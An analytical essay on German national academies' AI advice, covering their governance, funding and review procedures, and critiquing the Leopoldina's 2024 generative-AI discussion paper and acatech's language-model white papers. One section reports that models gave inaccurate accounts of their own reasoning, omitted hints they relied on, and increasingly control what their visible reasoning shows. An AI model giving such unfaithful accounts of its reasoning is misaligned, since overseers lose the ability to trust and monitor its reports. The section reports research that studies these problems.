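# Germany's national academies on AI: Leopoldina, acatech and their statements

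## The three academies, their presidents and how their advice is made

Germany has three academy organisations that advise government and the public at national level, and all three have published on artificial intelligence (AI). The German National Academy of Sciences Leopoldina, based in Halle, is a learned society that covers nearly every field of research. acatech, the German Academy of Science and Engineering in Munich, brings scientists together with companies. The Union of the German Academies of Sciences and Humanities, or Academies' Union, is the umbrella body of eight regional academies. None of them can make decisions for the state. How much weight one of their papers deserves depends a good deal on who wrote it, who checked it and in whose name it appeared.

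### What each body is and who pays for it

The Leopoldina dates from 1652 and has about 1,700 members. In 2008 the Joint Science Conference, in which the federal and state governments coordinate research policy, made it Germany's national academy, with the added tasks of representing German science abroad and advising politicians and the public. According to the Leopoldina's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the federal research ministry pays 80 percent of the core budget and the state of Saxony-Anhalt pays the other 20. The total in 2025 was 13.8 million euros, of which about 1.6 million went to two academies for younger researchers. The sum had not grown for five years, and since 2022 the Leopoldina has used more than 1.8 million euros carried over from earlier budgets to cover rising costs.

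acatech is much younger. It began in 2002 as a council for the engineering sciences and took its present form in 2007. It has more than 700 members, whom it admits for their scientific work, and a Senate of more than 100 companies and institutions. The academy's *Transparency* page (acatech) lists three contributors of equal size to its core funding: the federal government, the 16 Länder (the German states) together, and Bavaria once more on its own account. That came to 3.75 million euros in 2021, with public and private project money on top. Industry's role is built into the leadership. The members elect twelve of the up to 18 voting seats on the Presidium, the body that directs acatech's scientific work, and the Senate elects six.

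The Academies' Union is mainly a research organisation. It coordinates the Academies' Programme, which *Prof. Dr. Christoph Markschies ist neuer Präsident der Akademienunion* (2022), from the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities (BBAW), describes as Germany's largest humanities and social-science programme for long-running work on cultural heritage. The federal government and the Länder appear to share the cost, since the Leopoldina's accounts label a Union grant for editing the letters of the zoologist Ernst Haeckel as half federal and half state money. The BBAW often stands in for the regional academies in national policy advice, and Markschies has been president of both the BBAW and the Union since 2022.

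| Body | President | Field | In office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopoldina | Gerald Haug | climate science | March 2020 to February 2025 |
| Leopoldina | Bettina Rockenbach | economics | since 1 March 2025 |
| acatech, science side | Jan Wörner | civil engineering | March 2021 to June 2025 |
| acatech, science side | Claudia Eckert | IT security | since 1 July 2025 |
| acatech, industry side | Karl-Heinz Streibich | software industry | in office in March 2021 |
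| acatech, industry side | Thomas Weber | engineering, car industry | March 2023 to March 2026 |
| acatech, industry side | Siegfried Russwurm | engineering, electrical industry | since 1 April 2026 |
| Academies' Union | Christoph Markschies | theology and history | since May 2022 |

Rockenbach is the Leopoldina's 28th president and the first woman to lead it. Her research uses game theory and experiments to study when people cooperate. Of the current presidents, Eckert works closest to AI. She directs a Fraunhofer institute for applied security and, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *acatech Executive Committee elects Claudia Eckert as President*, sits on Bavaria's AI council. Russwurm spent nine years on the Siemens executive board, led the Federation of German Industries until 2024 and, according to acatech (2026), chairs the supervisory boards of thyssenkrupp and the Voith Group.

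The Union of the German Academies' *Board* page lists Andrea Rapp, Hans-Georg Kräusslich and Irene Dingel as vice-presidents, but its opening sentence names Reiner Anderl, Daniel Göske and Dingel, who took office with Markschies in 2022. The list is almost certainly the current one, because Rapp succeeded Anderl as head of the Academy of Sciences and Literature Mainz on 1 July 2025, according to the academy's *Andrea Rapp elected as new president* (2025).

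### From topic to publication at the Leopoldina

According to the Leopoldina's *Policy Advice in Germany*, the academy's specialist committees, members and office staff propose most topics for its papers, and politicians ask for a paper only occasionally. For a statement, the most formal kind of paper, the proposers write an outline that lists possible authors. The committees discuss it, and the twelve-member Presidium decides whether to set up a working group. The outline may then go to a Standing Committee on which the Leopoldina, acatech and the Union's academies sit. If another academy wants to take part, the working group becomes a joint one.

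The Presidium also makes the final decision on who the authors are. They need not be members or live in Germany. They work unpaid and in a personal capacity, and the Leopoldina's *Frequently asked questions* rule out representing an association or lobby group. People from business, politics and interest groups normally attend expert discussions as guests. Those with close links to research can join the group itself, but only in individual cases and with reasons given.

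Since May 2021 a separate set of rules has governed conflicts of interest. Scientists who propose a project submit a questionnaire about their interests with the proposal. Everyone else who will share responsibility for the result fills one in once the Presidium has approved the project. The Leopoldina's *Rules for Dealing with Conflicts of Interest in the Science-Based Advice* (2021) exclude anyone whose own or relatives' finances are affected by the advice. Other ties are judged case by case. They include a paid post at a company with an economic stake in the advice, paid consulting on the matter in the past three years, and research money from a donor who would like a particular answer. Staff check the forms, a mediation panel assesses doubtful cases and the Executive Board decides.

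Two features soften these rules. Under a June 2024 clarification, scientists must declare a seat on a company's supervisory board, but the seat is not in principle a ground for exclusion. The process is also confidential. The published paper carries a note that the authors had to disclose their interests, but it does not include what the review of those interests found.

The group then works for one or two years. Its meetings and drafts stay internal. Members aim for consensus, and if they don't reach it, they are supposed to set out their differing opinions in the text. The Presidium examines the draft before it goes to outside reviewers, usually five to ten experts from Germany and abroad who took no part in the discussions. The group has to revise the text and respond to the reviews in writing, giving reasons where it disagrees. As publisher, the Presidium is responsible for the content.

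AI changes a lot in two years. The Leopoldina has an accelerated approval process for urgent statements, and after the coronavirus pandemic it added "focus groups", which monitor a subject continuously and can publish at short notice. It says they complement its slower work rather than replace it.

### acatech's route, and whose view a paper carries

acatech takes topics from its members' networks, from initiatives elsewhere in the academy, and from government, above all federal ministries that commission work directly. acatech's *Qualitätsmanagement-Handbuch* (2026), its quality-management handbook, sets out the steps that follow. Staff and a designated project leader, who must be an academy member, draw up a short project profile and sound out possible funders. Only then does the proposal go to the Presidium. The handbook bars funders from influencing the content of the advice, but it also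 concedes that a project's direction can change during those early funding talks. That looks like the softest spot in the procedure, since a funder hardly needs to touch the conclusions after helping to shape the question.

An acatech project group normally has no more than 15 members from science and business. Scientists must declare conflicts of interest at the first meeting. For members from industry, acatech considers their company's name sufficient disclosure. Unlike the Leopoldina, which mostly hears from industry experts outside its groups, acatech deliberately includes them as members.

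How acatech reviews and releases a finished text depends on the series. Only papers in the series acatech POSITION present the academy's own views. Three reviewers, including a Presidium member who leads the review and at least one person from outside acatech, usually have ten working days to assess the paper. If the project leader and the lead reviewer cannot agree on a change, the project leader decides the wording and the Presidium is told of the dispute. The Presidium then checks that the authors have dealt with the reviews and looks at the main messages again from a political and communications angle. If it approves the paper, the group's claims become the academy's. Papers in the series IMPULS, STUDIE and DISKUSSION present their authors' views and have a shorter review, in which Presidium members responsible for the field comment on the draft and recommend it to the academy's leadership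 for release. Papers from Plattform Lernende Systeme, the AI expert network attached to acatech, must also follow one of acatech's release procedures.

Similarly, a Leopoldina statement expresses the academy's position, while a discussion paper is a contribution by its named authors. Those authors can file their conflict-of-interest forms as late as the day they submit the text, and the Presidium decides whether to publish if a problem turns up. A policy brief is a short explanation of a current topic for political decision-makers. The Leopoldina does not specify whose view a policy brief expresses, so it may not express the academy's position.

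In practice, the distinction between an academy's position and its authors' opinion is not always clear. In August 2025 the Leopoldina published a discussion paper on social media and young people's mental health, which recommended keeping children under 13 off social media accounts. Formally, the paper expressed the opinion of its authors, but the academy's annual report cites it as an outstanding example of the academy's advisory work. The media mentioned it almost 2,500 times by the end of the year.

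### The joint statement of 2021

The Leopoldina, acatech and the Union of the German Academies jointly issued the statement *Digitalisation and Democracy* in June 2021, with the Leopoldina in the lead. The working group's spokespeople were Johannes Buchmann, a computer scientist and cryptographer at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Judith Simon, professor of ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg. According to the Leopoldina's *Digitization and democracy*, their brief was to look at new opportunities for political self-determination as well as the risks, with the public sphere as the main subject.

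The academies' criticism of platforms starts by comparing them with newspapers and broadcasters, which mostly produce their own content and have editors select it by professional standards. Platforms mostly show other people's content, and algorithms select it separately for each user. The algorithms use extensive data about users' behaviour to keep them on the platform for longer, because the platform earns its money from advertising. Network effects then concentrate the market in a few large companies, whose commercial sorting rules shape what much of the public sees. Existing rules obliged platforms to delete illegal content and disclose their selection criteria, but the academies judged these remedies insufficient.

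They only partly blamed algorithms, writing that people with extreme political views mainly choose sources that agree with them anyway. Microtargeting is the use of personal data to influence individual users. They wrote that its success was unclear and that it had so far played an insignificant part in German and European politics.

The central recommendation was still drastic. Each platform should have to pay for an independent body, with members from government, civil society and the users, that takes binding decisions on the principles by which the platform selects content. The body would secure room for the full range of topics and positions that matter to the public. Users could have individual decisions reviewed, such as the deletion of a post. The Leopoldina's newsletter (2021) headed its interview with Buchmann "Our report pleads for new laws". It is not obvious that government representatives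 should have a vote on how private platforms rank political speech, even in a pluralistic body, and much depends on who appoints the other members.

Other recommendations were closer to existing practice:

- Platforms should open their databases to non-commercial research, with an independent body ruling on requests for access.
- Public broadcasters should be free to publish press-like text online, which German rules prohibited.
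- Organisations that support victims of digital violence should have the right to go to court in cases of wider significance.
- Schools should teach statistics and the handling of data across subjects.
- The state should fund new forms of digital participation and non-profit journalism for at least six years.

AI appears by name in one recommendation, which calls for more research on explainable and fair algorithms and for their use in practice. The academies took "explainable" to mean that people can understand the important criteria behind a decision, and "fair" to mean that the decision respects democratic values and fundamental rights, especially equal treatment.

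### The terms and the law that came after

In 2021, the academies were worried about AI that sorted posts and made decisions about people. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 moved the debate to generative AI, which produces new text, images, video or other content from patterns learned in training data. The Leopoldina's main contribution on generative AI was a discussion paper in 2024. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The Leopoldina's *Artificial intelligence and society* warns that plausible text may be false and that users often cannot tell. Large language models are a type of foundation model, which developers train on wide-ranging data and then build into many different applications, so one flaw in the model can affect many of them.

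The EU AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, sets duties by level of risk. It leaves minimal-risk systems such as spam filters alone. Its transparency duties require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake (a deceptively real artificial video or voice). High-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, medicine, the courts or hiring, need risk analysis, human control and close monitoring. The Act bans a few uses, including systems that score people's social behaviour. It also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, roughly the law's name for foundation models. Companies outside the EU must also comply if they offer their systems on the EU market.

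## The Leopoldina's 2024 discussion paper on generative AI

The Leopoldina published its main paper on generative AI, "Generative AI – Beyond Euphoria and Simple Solutions", almost two years after ChatGPT's release. In it, Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg (2024) describe seven problems that they think public debate had neglected. They wanted to counter both promises of salvation and warnings of doom.

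Judith Simon, an ethicist in Hamburg, was one of two spokespeople for the academies' 2021 joint statement. Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann is a professor of public law and the law of digitalisation in Cologne. Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer scientist in Tübingen who works on the theory of machine learning, is the only one of the three listed as a member of the Leopoldina. All three belonged to the Leopoldina's focus group on digitalisation, according to its *Discussion Paper on the responsible development and use of generative AI*. The German edition appeared on 17 October 2024. The English edition followed on 17 December, according to the Leopoldina's *Beyond simple solutions* (2024).

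Like every Leopoldina discussion paper, this one gives its authors' views, not the academy's position. According to a note at the front, even the authors may not agree on everything.

### Bias and the choice to correct it

A system that learns from data picks up the values and inequalities it contains and, unless someone intervenes, carries them into its decisions. Simon and colleagues therefore call such systems inherently conservative. In 2024, for example, an AI trained on data from 1950 would still decide by the standards of 1950.

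De-biasing means changing the data or the model to reduce these distortions. The discussion paper illustrates the difficulty with Google's Gemini, which depicted the founding fathers of the United States, all of them white men, with various skin colours and genders. According to the paper, whether a picture should show society as it was or counteract its inequalities depends on what the picture is for, since an advertising campaign is different from a depiction of history. Developers make a value judgement even when they leave the bias alone, and many users never notice.

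Choosing a fairness metric, a number that shows how equally a system treats different groups, is also a value judgement. The paper gives no example, but one is a bank that lends to two groups. The bank could aim to approve the same share of all applicants in each group, or the same share of those who would repay. If the groups repay at different rates, the bank can meet both aims only by lending to a larger share of the non-payers in one group. It can show mathematically that the aims conflict, but choosing between them takes a value judgement.

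### Why an explanation can mislead

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to show people why an AI system gave a certain result, often after the fact. In the discussion paper's example, a bank's AI refuses Mr Schmidt a loan, and a second program explains that he is too old and his income is too low. The paper's objection is that a complex model has no single true reason for its decision. The second program looks for plausible reasons afterwards, and there are several ways to do that.

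Much of this argument comes from earlier work that von Luxburg co-wrote. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person, which was based on 12 facts from a standard data set on income. The methods differed on which facts had mattered. One gave great weight to the first fact, while another ranked the ninth fact as the most important.

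In an invented example of how this can happen, the bank gives two points for every 1,000 euros of yearly income, subtracts one point for every year of age and lends to anyone with at least 6 points. Mr Schmidt, who is 64 and earns 30,000 euros a year, scores 60 minus 64, or minus 4, so the bank refuses him.

One common kind of explanation compares the applicant with a reference group. If the bank's average customer is 44 and earns 32,000 euros, Mr Schmidt's age lowers his score by 20 points and his income lowers it by only 4, so the explanation is that he is too old. If the bank instead compares him with customers of his own age, who earn 40,000 euros on average, his age makes no difference and his income lowers his score by 20 points, so the explanation is that he earns too little. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, for example that he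 would have got the loan with 5,000 euros more. All three explanations are correct, but the second and third leave out his age.

Anyone who could read the rule would spot the age penalty. A real model may have hundreds of inputs and no readable rule, so the bank has far more freedom in how it explains a decision. According to Bordt and colleagues, it can adjust the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference group and the exact shape of the boundary between yes and no. They conclude that an outside examiner can at best check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision. Testing the decisions directly would be better, for example with pairs of applications that differ only in age.

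The English edition of the Leopoldina paper obscures that option. It says that even extensive outside checks cannot show whether a "decision" was reasonable or manipulated. The German original, *Generative KI* (2024), says "explanation", which fits the research much better.

The Leopoldina paper also omits an important limit on the criticism by Bordt and colleagues, who aimed it at adversarial situations, in which the person who explains and the person who asks have opposing interests. They think the same methods have many uses where interests align, as when developers debug a model or a company builds a diagnostic tool with doctors. The paper's conclusion that after-the-fact explanations of complex models do not help is therefore broader than the evidence behind it.

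The paper describes a further difficulty with large language models. To explain why a model wrote a certain text, someone would have to show which parts of the context it drew on, and according to the paper, no known technique could do this. Researchers were trying to get the models to explain themselves, but the paper considers the results unreliable because a model produces its explanation in the same way as any other plausible text. The paper borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for language that blurs the line between truth and lies.

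### Deception, data and shared errors

The authors distinguish four ways in which generative AI can deceive people:

- Users may not know that they are talking to a machine. This matters in customer service and far more in psychotherapy.
- Users may know it and still credit the machine with empathy or understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot ELIZA had this effect on people in the 1960s.
- The output may be fake. Criminals clone voices to defraud relatives, and fabricated recordings can turn up in election campaigns or as evidence in court.
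- Users may misjudge what the software around the model is doing. A click in a search engine or PDF reader used to open information that already existed, and now it may generate something new.

The last of these is the most original. A label saying "AI" is little help to readers who can't tell which parts of a page the software retrieved and which it made up.

Companies and public authorities can also use AI to draw conclusions about people from their data. Those people don't know what others have inferred about them, so they can hardly protect themselves. A company might use what it knows about someone's preferences or money worries to set one-sided contract terms. Authors and artists have a related complaint, because developers often trained models on their work without telling or paying them. Simon and colleagues found no convincing concept for giving either group a fair share or the final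 say.

The Leopoldina's 2024 discussion paper calls AI a kind of critical infrastructure because so many products depend on it and users rarely see it. Different applications often use the same foundation model, or models trained on the same data, so they share errors and biases. If many employers screen job applicants with the same model, a candidate it wrongly rejects may be turned away by all of them, and neither the candidate nor the employers will necessarily know why.

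Many companies and people shape such a system before it reaches a user, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the result. How much control people keep also varies. A person who uses AI to draft a job application still decides what to send. In other systems the AI decides and a person can step in only in exceptional cases, and in some nobody can change the decision. The paper also states that it is technically impossible to reproduce an AI's decisions in order to check them. This is too strong, because an operator who has stored the model version, the input and the settings can usually rerun a decision and get the same result or something close to it, though outsiders normally can't.

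Open systems would help with that, since outsiders can examine their data, methods and models. Open models also remain available when a company changes its terms, and they let people build tools for small languages that offer little profit. The paper cites AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as a warning because the company released it in May 2024 without its source code. That example was out of date by the time the English edition appeared, since Google DeepMind had released the code for non-commercial use in November. But anyone can alter an open model to mass-produce fake news or hate comments. The paper doesn't choose between open and closed systems, but it says the present arrangement, in which people get seemingly free access to opaque commercial systems, is probably the worst combination.

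### What the authors recommend and what they leave open

The paper makes at least four recommendations, though it does not collect them in a list. Groups that may suffer discrimination should take part in decisions about de-biasing, especially for influential systems, and developers should not make these decisions alone. Where an explanation is essential, users should choose simpler models that people can interpret directly, such as decision trees, even if quality suffers somewhat. Foundation models should meet high standards of transparency and quality. Lawmakers urgently need to regulate because, according to the paper, the EU AI Act and other laws cover many of the risks insufficiently or not at all.

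The second recommendation works well for Mr Schmidt, since a decision tree can assess a loan application. But a decision tree can't summarise a criminal file, which is one of the paper's examples of a task that demands transparency. For such tasks, the paper in effect advises using generative AI with extreme caution or not at all. It asks who would check the summary of a long court record in everyday practice, and whether checking it would leave any time saved. That's a good question, though a lawyer could check the cited passages without rereading the whole file.

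The other recommendations lack the detail a ministry would need. The paper doesn't specify who would choose the affected groups, whether the groups' views would bind anyone, what a foundation model would have to disclose or which articles of the AI Act fall short. It acknowledges this at the end, stating that there is "no simple, general answer or ready-to-use solution".

The Leopoldina's account of the paper has become more flattering. In its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025), the academy wrote that the paper "sketches" problem areas. In the report for 2025, it credited the authors with "concrete guidelines" for stressing that trust in generative AI must come from responsible design, regulation and public negotiation. The earlier description is the accurate one, because these principles are sensible but wouldn't tell a developer or an official what to do next.

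### How the claims have held up

The English edition of the Leopoldina's 2024 discussion paper states that no technique can trace what a model has drawn on for a given text, and that it is hard to imagine anyone finding one. The German edition makes the narrower claim that no technique can do this "von außen" (from outside). The omission of those two words in English matters because researchers have since made progress by examining models from the inside.

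Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the internal steps behind answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of the model, mapped which internal features influenced which, and then tested the map by changing features in the original. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When they swapped in features for California, it answered Sacramento. The method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so no court could rely on it. It also requires access to the model's internals, which is limited for closed models to the company and people it approves. Still, it is the kind of technique that the Leopoldina paper described as hard to imagine.

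The Leopoldina's 2024 discussion paper was right to distrust models' explanations of themselves. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 along two internal paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of carrying the one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

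The problem persists in better models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. According to the institute, other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

The Leopoldina's 2024 discussion paper tells readers not to be distracted by "pseudo debates" about the singularity, the end of humanity through AI, the dissolution of the labour market, legal personality for AI and the supposed consciousness of chatbots. It argues that current systems have neither understanding nor consciousness and only recombine patterns statistically. This argument is relevant to whether chatbots are conscious, but it does little to settle the questions about jobs or human survival, since a machine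 could replace workers or cause a catastrophe without understanding anything.

The claim about understanding has also become harder to use as a guide to what AI can do. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that outside computer checks also confirmed the result. The proof would have been unexpected to anyone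 who took "purely statistical" to mean "limited to reshuffling what people have already written".

The discussion paper can be defended well against this objection. It was about the systems of 2024 and said "currently". It used "understanding" to mean a grasp of meaning, which a correct proof doesn't show that Claude has. Mathematicians also didn't have to trust Claude's account of its own reasoning, because a separate program, Lean, could check the result. This fits the paper's demand for results that people can verify, though court judgments and loan decisions have no equivalent of Lean. The paper's philosophical claim can therefore still be true, but if a system without understanding can prove the Riemann hypothesis, its lack of understanding is no longer much reassurance about anything else.

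The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs in the United States was 19 percent below that of their peers. In *Generative AI*, the Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The Leopoldina paper can be defended as dismissing only the extreme prediction that the labour market would dissolve, which has not happened, but it offers no alternative account of how AI affects jobs. Its seven problems do not include work, and its closing list of further issues mentions only the often precarious conditions of people who help to develop and run AI.

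Not everyone at the academy treats catastrophe as a distraction. Thomas Lengauer, a computer scientist on the Presidium, said in a newsletter interview that AI can be "misused in catastrophic ways" (Leopoldina 2025). He was talking about misuse by people, a more modest claim than that AI might end humanity.

### Reception

The paper seems to have drawn little public debate, and detailed published criticism is hard to find. The French information service LaLIST, in *Beyond simple solutions*, passed on the academy's announcement without comment. The Leopoldina invited Simon to speak on ethics and trustworthy AI at its annual assembly in September 2025, according to the Leopoldina's *Transformation in research and society* (2025). At the same assembly it honoured Zeynep Akata, a Munich researcher in explainable AI, with a prize awarded jointly with the Commerzbank foundation. The award is consistent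 with the paper, in which Simon and her co-authors call explainable AI an important field but caution against overloading it with expectations.

On 1 October 2025 the Leopoldina and Die Junge Akademie, an academy for younger researchers, held a one-hour online debate on the paper, the first in a series of "Lunchtalks". Simon discussed how to build trust in generative AI with Ronja Kemmer, a member of parliament for the governing CDU/CSU, and Niki Kilbertus, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Munich and member of Die Junge Akademie (*Leopoldina Lunchtalk*). The new government's coalition agreement had set different priorities from the paper's, including competitiveness and an innovation-friendly application of the AI Act.

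A later discussion paper that Spiecker co-wrote, on social media and young people's mental health, drew a far bigger response, with nearly 2,500 media mentions. The Leopoldina gives no such figure in its accounts of the generative AI paper. Besides the minimum age of 13, the social media paper proposed a legal requirement for parental consent for 13- to 15-year-olds. It also proposed that platforms limit addictive functions for everyone under 18, and that the EU's planned digital identity wallet could prove users' ages without giving away their data. Because the evidence of harm is incomplete, the paper relied on the precautionary principle, under which the state may act on signs of harm before scientists have established how large the risk is.

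Politicians took up these proposals quickly. Spiecker and her co-authors were often invited to present their expertise, including at a meeting of three states' education ministers. In November 2025 the education committee of Saxony-Anhalt's parliament held a public hearing on the paper. Most of the experts there supported most of the recommendations, and their main objection was to a uniform ban on private smartphones in schools up to year 10. Much of the difference is probably because children and phones are an easier subject for the news than foundation models, but the paper also proposed age limits that politicians could adopt, amend or reject.

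## Language models and regulation: acatech's expert platform and the G7 academies

The Leopoldina's 2024 discussion paper concentrated on the risks of generative AI. acatech's advice on the subject comes mainly from Plattform Lernende Systeme, the AI expert network based at the academy, and starts from how German companies could use the technology. The Leopoldina has also co-signed statements in which the national academies of the G7 countries demand strict controls on the most powerful systems.

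### A network with a minister in the chair

The federal research ministry founded the platform in 2017 at acatech's suggestion and funds it. Its roughly 200 members come from research, business and civil society and work unpaid in seven groups. An office at acatech coordinates them and publishes their papers. A steering committee, chaired jointly by the research minister and an acatech president, decides the platform's direction. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme (2025), Dorothee Bär and Claudia Eckert took over as chairs in 2025 from Bettina Stark-Watzinger and Jan Wörner.

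Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025), a progress report, describes the network as an independent broker. That description is generous, since the ministry appoints the steering committee and the minister who helps chair it is also one of the people it advises. In September 2025, eight of the committee's 14 members worked for companies, including SAP, Bosch, Infineon and the translation firm DeepL. The working groups are more mixed. The one on employment, for example, includes trade unionists and the employers' confederation.

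Ute Schmid, a computer scientist in Bamberg, and Volker Tresp, a professor of machine learning in Munich, lead the group on technology and data science. The group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics has two halves. Jörn Müller-Quade, a cryptographer in Karlsruhe, and Detlef Houdeau of the chipmaker Infineon lead the half on IT security and privacy. Frauke Rostalski, a professor of criminal law in Cologne, and Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist in Tübingen, lead the half on law and ethics. Judith Simon, co-author of the Leopoldina's discussion paper, also belongs to that group.

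Heesen's views differ from those of a trade association. In the progress report she compares the AI behind online communication to a road network owned by large American companies, which also decide the routes, traffic lights and speed. She wants the people who use this AI to control it.

### The plan for a German language model

The technology group published two white papers on large language models in 2023. The first, on research, came out on 24 May, according to *White Paper* (2023), an announcement by MCML, the Munich research centre to which Tresp belongs. As acatech's *Large Language Models (White Paper)* summarises it, the models' results were often flawed or biased, but German researchers were well placed to work on this if Europe built an ecosystem for developing such models. Alexander Löser, a data scientist at the Berliner Hochschule für Technik, complained in the Plattform Lernende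 Systeme press release that German lacked a model powerful enough for commercial use.

The second paper, *Große Sprachmodelle entwickeln und anwenden* ("Developing and applying large language models"), followed in December and covers business use. Löser and Tresp wrote it with Johannes Hoffart and Daniel Dahlmeier of SAP and Betty van Aken of Löser's university. It is a working-group paper, not an acatech position.

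They saw dependence on foreign models as the problem. The most advanced models came from the United States and China, their makers often kept them closed, and outsiders could not check whether the training data complied with European law. The training data also included little German. Meta's Llama 2, then a popular free model, was trained on 2 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), of which 0.17 percent were German. BLOOM, an open model that volunteers had trained on a French supercomputer, met many of the transparency criteria under discussion in Europe, but its training data contained no German.

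The main recommendation was therefore a large, open collection of German text that companies could use commercially. Löser and Tresp put the need at a few hundred billion tokens, which they equated with 10 to 15 terabytes. The figure in the platform's press release was 20 terabytes. Both sizes look far too high. The paper's list of data sets includes CulturaX, which contains 27 terabytes of web text in many languages. German makes up 5.66 percent of it, or 357 billion tokens, which at that rate takes up only about 1.5 terabytes.

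Roughly enough German text already existed in one place, and the obstacle was copyright law. Collections like CulturaX contain copyrighted pages, and their distributors rely on the American doctrine of fair use. Licensing the text instead is slow. By 2017 the keepers of the German Reference Corpus, a linguists' collection of 55 billion words, had signed licence agreements with more than 200 rights holders, and they still could not open it to commercial users. The white paper suggests that licensing lawyers should help build the new collection, but it doesn't propose changing copyright law.

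Löser and Tresp estimated that the project, from collecting the text to testing the finished model, would cost 15 to 20 million euros. Most of that would pay for 20 to 30 specialists. Computing for a model on the level of ChatGPT 3.5 would cost 2 to 3 million euros for 2 to 3 million hours of processor time, or about three to four months on 1,000 graphics processors.

The German model was modest in both price and ambition. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the paper itself predicted that the large technology companies would go on building models at a scale few others could reach. A company that cared only about quality would have had little reason to choose the German model. The better argument for it was confidentiality. The paper describes three ways for a company to get a language model: train its own, rent access to someone else's, or adapt an open one. Few companies can afford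 to train their own. Renting means sending data to the provider, which many companies are unwilling or not allowed to do with contracts or medical records. An adapted open model can be small enough to run behind the company's own firewall.

Löser and Tresp were fairly unconcerned about computing power. They thought Europe's machines could train a large language model, though Germany had only 36 of the world's 500 fastest computers, against 150 in the United States. However, researchers in other fields needed the same machines, and the German AI industry association wanted a computing centre for AI alone. Löser and Tresp recommended using existing capacity better and expanding it as demand grew. They also wanted statistics that separate AI computing from other uses, because nobody could plan the expansion without them.

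They were more worried about a shortage of skilled people. They counted 30 to 40 German research groups that combined language processing with machine learning, which produced perhaps 60 to 80 new PhDs a year. At AI start-ups, 35 percent of jobs were vacant. The paper proposes company placements in the fourth or fifth year of a doctorate and access to large processor clusters for master's students. It also recommends giving specialists in other fields time off from their normal duties to develop models with computer scientists, as the Charité hospital in Berlin already does for some of its junior doctors.

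Two of the paper's five authors worked at SAP, and its example of automatic document processing is SAP software. The paper also recommends the German start-up Aleph Alpha, in which SAP had invested, as a European alternative to OpenAI. Johannes Otterbach, one of four industry experts the authors interviewed, had just joined nyonic, another start-up on their list of alternatives. The paper discloses all these ties, and open data would have helped SAP's competitors as well. Still, this group was unlikely to ask whether companies should be using language models at all. The authors left the social and ethical effects to later publications.

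The paper counted a planned Intel chip factory in Magdeburg as a gain for European independence, but Intel cancelled the project in 2025. It also listed the Finnish laboratory Silo AI among the alternatives to non-European providers, but the American chipmaker AMD bought the laboratory in 2024.

### The AI Act from inside a company

Löser and Tresp saw the AI Act, then still a draft, as an opportunity. They argued that building the German data set to the Act's standards would let companies invest without fear of legal trouble later. Since then, the platform has mostly explained the Act. It published a short guide in June 2024 and a paper on medical devices in September 2025. The paper notes that smaller manufacturers often lack the staff and expertise to meet the new requirements.

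The most substantial discussion is a double interview in the Plattform Lernende Systeme progress report. Corina Apachiţe runs the AI department at the car supplier AUMOVIO and co-leads the platform's group on innovation and business models. She expects the Act to reward companies that comply early, because customers will trust their products more, and she notes that carmakers have long experience with safety standards. But she worries about time, and says the Act adds to existing documentation duties and makes products more expensive. AI development is much faster than car development, so if each AI component has to go through the classic process, a product may be out of date on the day production starts.

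Ruth Janal, a law professor in Bayreuth and a member of the law and ethics group, defends the Act's design. It defines high risk mainly by field of use, such as education, credit scoring or border control, rather than by technology, so new techniques don't make the definition obsolete. The European Commission can also add fields later. The Act also spares companies from having to deal with different national rules. She sees two weak points. Developers must train high-risk systems on representative data, but European data protection law sometimes prevents this. International technology companies have also often ignored European data protection and competition rules, so she calls for effective enforcement and a stronger European AI industry.

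### What the G7 academies asked for

The national academies of the G7 countries send joint statements, known as Science7, to governments before each yearly summit to inform the leaders and the public, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2024). *Artificial Intelligence and Society* was one of six statements for the 2024 summit in Apulia. The Leopoldina dates it to 12 April 2024 and names Italy's Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei as the lead academy. Gerald Haug, then president of the Leopoldina, signed on its behalf.

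The statement has 12 points on four pages, and the second is the most demanding. Under this point, as AI systems become more capable and "present greater risks to human control", developers will have to provide formal safety guarantees before deploying them. Ideally, independent bodies should test the systems and monitor them after deployment. Under the tenth point, society draws the red lines through regulators and democratic processes, and developers must demonstrate that their systems do not cross them.

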